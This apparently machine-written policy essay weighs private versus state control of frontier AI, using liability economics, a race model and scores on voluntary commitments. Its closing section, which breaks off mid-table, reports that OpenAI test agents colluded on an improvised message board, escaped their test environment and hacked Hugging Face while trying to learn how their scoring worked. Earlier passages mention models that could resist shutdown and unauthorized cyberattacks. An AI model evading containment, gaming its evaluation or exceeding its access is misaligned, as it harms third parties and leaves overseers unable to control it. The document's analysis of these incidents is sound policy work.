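# Government or private control of advanced AI, and whether regulation is needed to keep control

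## What control of advanced AI means and who has it now

A small number of private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They decide when to train a new system, who may use it and when to switch it off. Governments buy these systems, test some of them and have begun to intervene in their release, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has nationalized AI development. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether this division of power should last. They often conflate two questions that need separate answers: whether people can keep these systems under control at all, and which people should be in charge of them.

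### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. A model's developer is the company or other body that trains it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

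Training needs data, skilled staff and above all computing power, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. In the first and most expensive phase, pre-training, the developer passes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. After training, the model is in effect its weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone with enough chips can run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad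 ones, and builds it into a product with an interface, filters and tools. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

That expense keeps the number of developers small. It does less to protect a finished model from imitators, because a smaller company can train a cheap "student" model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

In a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the model's weights and customers send their requests to the developer over the internet. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights. This choice probably affects control more than any other a developer makes. Whoever possesses the weights can run the model without restrictions or modify it for malicious purposes, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out. The model's safeguards are relatively easy to remove, and the spread of its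 weights is irreversible, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up its power to choose users, restrict uses and recall the model.

Cloud providers and chip makers also have some control over advanced AI. Some developers own their chips, while others rent them from cloud providers, which run large data centres for hire. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials in June 2026 to a weakness in one of Anthropic's models, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a sign that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators". Chip makers, led by Nvidia, supply the hardware, and governments decide where some of it may go. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese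 buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records described in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though none had shipped as of that month. American officials therefore have some influence over training runs in China, even though they have no authority to forbid them.

### Two senses of control

Technical control is the ability of people to make an AI system do what they intend, and to correct or stop it. Developers achieve it through engineering, and can have more or less of it. Decision rights determine who has the authority to decide whether to train a system, release it, use it for a given purpose or shut it down.

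Legal control and technical control can exist without each other. A company may have an undisputed right to switch off its model but be unable to do so, because the model has copied itself to machines elsewhere or because nobody notices in time what it is doing. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intent and people cannot correct or stop them, regardless of who owns the systems. A government may own a system that does exactly what officials ask, and the officials may ask it to monitor their political opponents. In that case technical control is complete, and the danger comes from the people who have it.

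Two events of 2026 show the difference on a smaller scale. In the first, frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Ownership of the models was not in question; the failure was one of technical control. In the second, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that it had done so by late that evening. Anthropic was able to shut the models off, but it and the government disagreed about who should have the authority to do so, and on what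 evidence.

The two senses of control depend on each other. A right to set permitted uses is only as effective as the safeguards that enforce it, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it suspects no company can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A state that took over that right now would have to rely on the same imperfect safeguards.

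### The decision rights and their holders

Authority over a frontier model divides into six rights:

- to train it, which includes the choice of how large and how capable to make it;
- to release it, whether as a product or as a file of weights;
- to grant access, above all in the period before general release;
- to set permitted uses, for instance in surveillance or weapons;
- to stop it, by ending a training run or withdrawing a model from use;
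- to take the profits.

In late 2026 the holders are, roughly, these:

| Right | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Developer, without a licence | Developer, with duties under the AI Act | Developer, with state steering of computing power |
| Release | Developer, after nominally voluntary federal review | Developer, with duties under the AI Act | Developer, after filing with the state |
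| Grant access | Developer and White House, on unpublished terms | Developer, unless Washington forbids it | Developer, under state guidance |
| Set permitted uses | Developer, over Pentagon objections | Developer, within the AI Act's prohibitions | Developer, within state priorities |
| Stop | Developer, or Commerce Department by export order | Developer, or European Commission by order | Developer, or state by instruction |
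| Take the profits | Shareholders | Shareholders, mostly of American companies | Private and quasi-private owners |

Control is hardest to describe in the United States, because law and practice differ there. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials may help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a major developer might decline to take part in such a scheme.

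So far, government pressure has reduced developers' control over their releases. The order dates from June 2, and the directive to Anthropic followed ten days later. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first show its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access, a choice developers used to make. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States has a de facto licensing system. The group is a political opponent of the administration and its label is debatable, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the claim that a developer changed its release plan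 because officials asked. The government completed its review framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check which release decisions developers still control.

Europe's own law cannot end its dependence on American AI developers. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, puts duties on anyone who supplies a frontier model there, but the leading suppliers are American. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines how a state with frontier developers can withdraw their models from states that have none. The June directive cut off European customers in this way until the Commerce Department allowed the models to return, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported less than three weeks later in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

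The table's entry for China follows The Cairo Review, which says that Beijing steers its companies through registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to own them. This is a commentator's reading of official policy, and it is better evidence of the leverage Beijing has than of how often Beijing uses it.

### From no special rules to state ownership

One can order most proposals for changing these arrangements by how much control they would move from the company to the state.

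At one end there are no special rules. Developers hold all six rights and answer only to the general law of contract, negligence and crime. Under self-regulation, companies also set their own safety rules, which no authority can enforce. This transfers none of the rights to the state, since companies can change the rules they set. One example is the voluntary accord that six American companies signed with Trump in September 2026. At a meeting in December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and each is to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

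Disclosure and liability rules leave every decision with the developer but change what it can hide and what it must pay for. A disclosure law gives the state information, but its effect depends a good deal on how its terms are defined. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines the term only for AI systems, which are finished products, and not for the models inside them, as LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Liability lets courts make a developer pay for externalities, the costs of its activity that fall on people who did not decide on it, but only after the harm has happened.

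In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control checks its safety practices. The company loses the final say on whether its precautions are good enough, but the state need not gain it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private certifiers supervised by the government. Developers could choose to take part in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This scheme would add an audit but remove some liability, which shows that a step along the range need not keep everything that came before it.

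Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, whereas all the milder arrangements let a developer go ahead until somebody stops it. It gives the state a veto over release or, in stricter versions, over training. The state needs expertise to use that veto sensibly. The US government's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and has no permanent head, according to an AP story that América TeVé published as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to rely on what the developer tells it, which leaves much of the real decision with the developer.

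Under soft nationalization, the state extensively directs companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review expects the United States to reach it in stages, from mandatory reporting, through government permission for risky deployments, to what it calls operational integration. That last stage would include classified development work, government direction of computing capacity, and secure sites for selected models. The state would then have a large say over access and permitted uses, while shareholders would still take most of the profits. The division of profits may also change, since Trump has shown interest in government equity stakes in the leading developers.

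Hard nationalization, in which the state owns and operates AI development, would transfer all six rights to the government, including profits. Some plans would give the government nearly as much control without it buying or seizing any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) studies a single project under direct US government control and notes that this would not require literal nationalization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually exclusively. Private developers would join because they could not train frontier models elsewhere, and perhaps four leading projects would become one. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to who makes the decisions at this end of the range, as it is in the middle.

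All of these steps change who holds authority, but they make a model easier to correct or stop only if the new holder uses that authority for this purpose, for example by delaying a release until the tests are finished.

### Recursive self-improvement

There may be little time for such tests if AI systems begin doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that researchers and companies now consider this a real possibility, and that the whole business of one start-up, Recursive, depends on it.

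Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code, according to a December 2026 AP summary. Developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, according to the Singapore Consensus. Forecasts of when AI will reach full self-improvement should be read with caution. The Cairo Review says that point may be less than a year away but acknowledges that it has no clear definition.

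This prospect affects both senses of control. If AI systems do the research and also much of the checking, people's technical control depends on whether the checking systems are trustworthy. For decision rights, the problem is timing. Developers can use a model inside the company before any customer sees it, and the American review window opens 30 days before release to outside partners. A model could therefore spend months helping to build its successor before the window opens. The executive order lets developers decide whether to tell the government about a model still under development. Lau and colleagues note that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

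## The argument that developers will not keep control without rules

Trahan's bill and others like it assume that developers, left to themselves, would take too little care. The case for that assumption comes mostly from the economics of accidents, and it does not require anyone at an AI company to be reckless or dishonest. Its steps are these:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the company that built the system.
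3. Competition punishes a developer that slows down to be careful.
4. Outsiders cannot see how safe a system is.
5. Some of the harm would be beyond compensation.
6. So developers' private incentives produce less safety than the public needs.

Harm to outsiders is an externality that AI shares with chemical plants, whose owners already face lawsuits, insurance premiums and damage to their reputations. The claims about competition, secrecy and compensation matter because they are reasons to expect those pressures to fail to restrain AI developers.

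### Premise 1: severe harm is possible

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from developers themselves. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models could "resist shutdown" and that new ones might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

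This evidence is weaker than it looks. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors may sue over a risk it left out but will seldom sue over one it exaggerated. The length of the list also proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400. Amodei's figure of one in four is a guess, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

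The reply is that the premise needs only a probability that is not negligible, because the potential loss is so large. A 1% chance of losing $20 trillion costs as much, on average, as the certain loss of $200 billion. Recent events support a more modest claim than the one in the filing, namely that a developer can fail to stop its own systems in time. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", but the damage was limited, and the episode is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can accept the premise and still put the odds of a catastrophe far below one in four, and lower odds justify spending less on caution.

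### Premise 2: much of the harm would fall on outsiders

Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to get Georgia's vote counts. These claims come from one side, though the plaintiffs cite press reports for them. Each alleged incident caused problems for a public institution rather than for the developer.

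The usual answer to an externality of this kind is tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. If a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. No regulator has to guess in advance which precautions those are. This is probably the best argument against special rules for AI, and it may well be right for harms that a company can afford to pay for.

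Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. Such an injurer treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on safety if it does.

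Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any accident but whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Each extra dollar of care then saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care.

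A hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion could spend $30 billion to halve the chance of a $20 trillion harm. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true probability of the harm, its size or the price of preventing it.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected loss to society | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
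| Expected loss to the developer | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Society would gain $100 billion from a precaution that costs $30 billion. The developer would save itself only $5 billion, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $6 trillion at stake. At the price of its share offering, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

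A different liability rule would change these numbers but not the decision. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that this gives the company a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful company escapes liability. If courts required the $30 billion precaution, taking it would save the developer its whole $10 billion of expected liability, which is still less than the precaution would cost. The stake needed to justify the precaution would fall from $6 trillion to $3 trillion.

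Shavell also treated care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. This is because the company can no longer lose in court what it has spent on safety. In the example, though, this raises the developer's saving only from $5 billion to about $5.15 billion.

In California, a developer cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, Athrappully (2026) reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. That makes it easier to win a judgment against a developer but does not increase the amount the developer can pay.

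Insurance could in principle strengthen the developer's incentive to take care. An insurer with enough capital would charge $200 billion to cover the whole risk in the example, and $100 billion if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. But a company whose own exposure is $10 billion has no reason to buy a $200 billion policy, and Shavell found that a risk-neutral injurer who cannot pay for the full harm will buy no cover. Forcing the company to buy cover helps only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover otherwise weakens the incentive to take care, since the policy pays out either way. Cover may also be unavailable. According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs cite a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic wrote that the entire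 insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

The judgment-proof problem therefore supports a narrower case for rules than their advocates sometimes make. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for the damage from a hacked database many times over. For harm of that size, the case for rules has to rest on something other than the company's limited assets, such as the difficulty of proving who caused the damage.

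### Premise 3: competition punishes caution

A developer that holds back a model loses customers to competitors that release theirs. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, The Tech Portal reported. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. A long pause would therefore reduce its income while it still owed many of those costs. Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures like its own.

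*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

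A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, so a team with enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 0.4 chance of success. Staying behind is worth only 0.3 to the follower, because it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. The follower would therefore race, so the leader has to cut its safety to stay ahead. The leader can stop cutting at 0.4. To overtake at that point,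 the follower would have to go down to 0.2, and overtaking would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 times 0.5).

In general, the leader's safety equals its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the safety is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the same team had a lead of 0.5, its safety would be 1, which means complete safety.

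Knowledge of capabilities can make things worse. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They drew capabilities at random from a range, and a wider range means that skill counts for more in the race and skimping on safety for less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

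| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. More knowledge is not always worse, however. In the second row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for teams to know every team's strength than only their own. Adding teams usually raises the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row rises to 67%.

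The model is too simple for these percentages to be read as forecasts. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that capabilities are either known exactly or not at all, and that the race happens in a single step. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments. Comments in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, include a suggestion to add a regulator and the point that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all.

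That last point is the main objection to the premise, because it means caution can be profitable. Customers want a model that follows their instructions and does not leak their files, and a developer will spend heavily to provide one even without rules. But customers are paying to protect themselves. A bank that uses an AI model to check contracts gains almost nothing from a precaution that makes a worldwide disaster slightly less likely, and a competing developer that skips the precaution can offer the bank a lower price or an earlier release.

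Founders may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about sales, because they would suffer in one like everyone else. Some of them talk about the danger constantly. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has some power to keep that promise, because ordinary shareholders cannot force the company to hurry. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

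This arrangement protects Anthropic from its shareholders but not from its competitors. In the race model, every team considers no outcome, including a rival's victory, worse than disaster. The teams still cut their precautions, because each reasons that somebody less careful may win if it holds back. Amodei's proposals fit this logic. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that he urged the whole industry to slow down in a September 2026 essay, writing that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He would not need the other companies to slow down if one company's restraint were enough. His promise on listing day is also only self-regulation.

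### Premise 4: outsiders cannot see how safe a system is

Until recently, governments heard about new frontier models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Officials had to judge the risks by speculating or by looking at harm that had already happened. The American review scheme now gives officials an earlier look at some models but gives the public no information.

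Developers also do not always know what their systems can do or have done. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit say that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done in July.

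One can object that outsiders see more than this suggests. Developers publish safety plans, and independent groups grade them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in summer 2025 on their preparations for extreme risks, and none scored above a D, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). If buyers and investors cared about such grades, careless companies would lose customers and funding without state intervention.

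There is little sign that the grades hurt any developer. Anthropic was among those given a D, yet its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period in 2025. Its customers may not have known about the grade or may have thought it unfair, but it did not keep them away. The grades also cover plans and research, which are limited evidence of how a particular model will behave.

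Reputation also restrains a developer less when other companies share the damage. Anthropic told its investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless developer would then push part of its reputational loss onto careful ones, which is another externality. And a company cannot lose more than it is worth, whether it pays victims in court or loses customers. In the worked example, the developer that fears for its reputation still has $1 trillion at stake against a harm of $20 trillion.

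In the race model, knowledge of capabilities can raise the danger, so making everything public is not an obvious cure. If a rule made developers publish how strong their unreleased models are, a leader might learn that a rival is close behind. Confidential checks of developers' safety practices would not reveal this.

### Premise 5: some harm would be beyond compensation

Damages, insurance and compensation funds all pay out after the event, which is good enough for most accidents. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic harm, which strikes about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, from existential harm, from which humanity never recovers. After existential harm, nobody could collect damages, or learn from the mistake and write a better rule.

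However, courts can sometimes act beforehand, and a defender of existing law could cite the November lawsuit. The plaintiffs want an injunction barring the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. They rely on California's unfair competition law, a general statute, and on the state's policies on frontier AI, public nuisance and computer security.

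If a judge granted the injunction, it would be a binding rule, so the plaintiffs and supporters of new legislation disagree about who should write the rule and on what authority, but agree that someone must be able to stop a developer before the harm occurs. The judge would also have to decide what counts as "more capable" without a statutory test or technical staff, which is a poor way to set such an important threshold.

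### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument is strongest for rare and enormous harms, where the damage far exceeds the company's assets, insurers cannot cover the difference, and customers have no reason to pay for prevention. It is weakest for frequent, visible harms that the company can afford to pay for, since lawsuits and lost sales can give it a strong reason to prevent them. The argument also does not establish how large the shortfall in safety is, because the probability of disaster and the cost of preventing it are both unknown.

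A failure of private incentives does not prove that rules would do better. Shavell thought direct safety regulation would help, since a company would have to take the required precautions before it could begin. He added that the value of regulation depends on whether the authority can devise suitable requirements. That is seriously in doubt when the developers themselves are unsure what makes a model safe.

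He also identified a problem that safety standards do not solve. Suppose the law forces the developer in the example to spend the $30 billion. Society still faces an expected loss of $100 billion, of which the developer bears $5 billion. The developer may therefore go ahead with a model that would not be worth building if it had to count the other $95 billion. A licensing authority could refuse to approve such a model.

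### Whether share offerings should wait for the law

In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, applied this reasoning to the stock market. The state grants shareholders the privilege of limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. The article argues that this privilege rests on the assumption that any harm a company does to others is insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. In its view, this assumption is false for frontier AI in the United States, so the state should not let developers sell shares to the public until it has made the assumption true.

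Shareholders face Shavell's problem on a smaller scale. Somebody who buys $1,000 of shares risks $1,000, whether the company causes $1 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. Warnings about human extinction need not deter such a buyer, and do not seem to have done so. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19. But buyers may have thought the warnings were exaggerated.

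The article asked Congress for a moratorium on public offerings by frontier developers. The new Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027, would then have a hundred days to make any such offering conditional on a federal licence. Licensees would need an independent evaluation before each deployment, along with insurance and compensation funds scaled to the plausible harm. An authority could pause training or deployment, and no contract for computing power could override it. Executives who overrode safety findings would be personally liable, and neither their company nor an insurer could cover that liability. Companies that are already publicly traded, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work. Congress has set precedents by requiring official approval before railroads and electric utilities could issue securities, and by opening nuclear power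 to private industry in 1954 only under federal licence.

The strongest part of the case is about the politics that would follow a stock market listing. According to the article, once pension and index funds hold the shares, millions of households will have a stake in defeating any proposal to slow AI down. Anthropic's shares could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, which many funds track, after 15 trading days. The founders' voting control would not prevent this, because these investors would pressure Congress rather than the board.

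A delay would have done much less to slow the technology. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, and alongside the offering it raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Limited liability also protects the owners of private companies, so a developer that never lists creates the same externality. The argument from limited liability is therefore an argument for requiring a licence to train or release frontier models, whoever owns the company. The registration also clearly benefited the public, because it made Anthropic disclose its risks and computing commitments in far more detail than before. The share offering mainly gave Congress leverage over Anthropic, and Congress lost that leverage when the company raised its $81.3 billion.

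## What companies did while the rules were voluntary

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models when Anthropic sold its shares. Since July 2023, when the first companies made safety promises to the White House, American developers have mostly written their own rules. Their conduct since then is an imperfect test of self-regulation. Some state laws and the EU's AI Act also applied to them, and no similar group of developers worked under strict rules over the same years for comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better, because most policies of both kinds were so recent.

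Some safety measures that look voluntary may be partly a response to the law, not just self-regulation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### Scores for the promises of 2023

Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

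Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier AI development, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum members' higher average is mildly reassuring, because they include the developers whose models pose most of the risk.

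The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the scores it reports for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. Other features of the method raised the scores. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies passed by default because they make no such models. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against that step.

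The scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises, and much of the wording was too vague to check. One promise was to work on "protecting children", without any definition of what that meant.

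### Promises that companies withdrew

Companies can also withdraw their voluntary promises. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on preparations for extreme risks. The best grade in that category was a D a year earlier, but reviewers choose their own weights, so a small rise may mean nothing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

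The grades come from a campaigning group, so a sceptic may discount them. The finding about withdrawn pledges is easier to check because the pledges were public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Between 2024 and 2026 the four companies also gradually abandoned their bans on military uses.

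The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

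The race model partly supports this change, since a leader in that model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. But a pledge with this condition lapses when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. The institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but no one could require it to.

The index does not settle whether laws work better than voluntary commitments, because its evidence is mixed and comes from only two companies. Mistral came last of the nine companies even though it is based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI legislation. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, avoided a failing grade, and the reviewers attributed its rating largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the company's own initiative.

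### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

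The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to attack anyone. They were trying to get passing scores on their test tasks, some of which were impossible, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that shows how much its staff had seen beforehand:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
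|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents could still use the board in June |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
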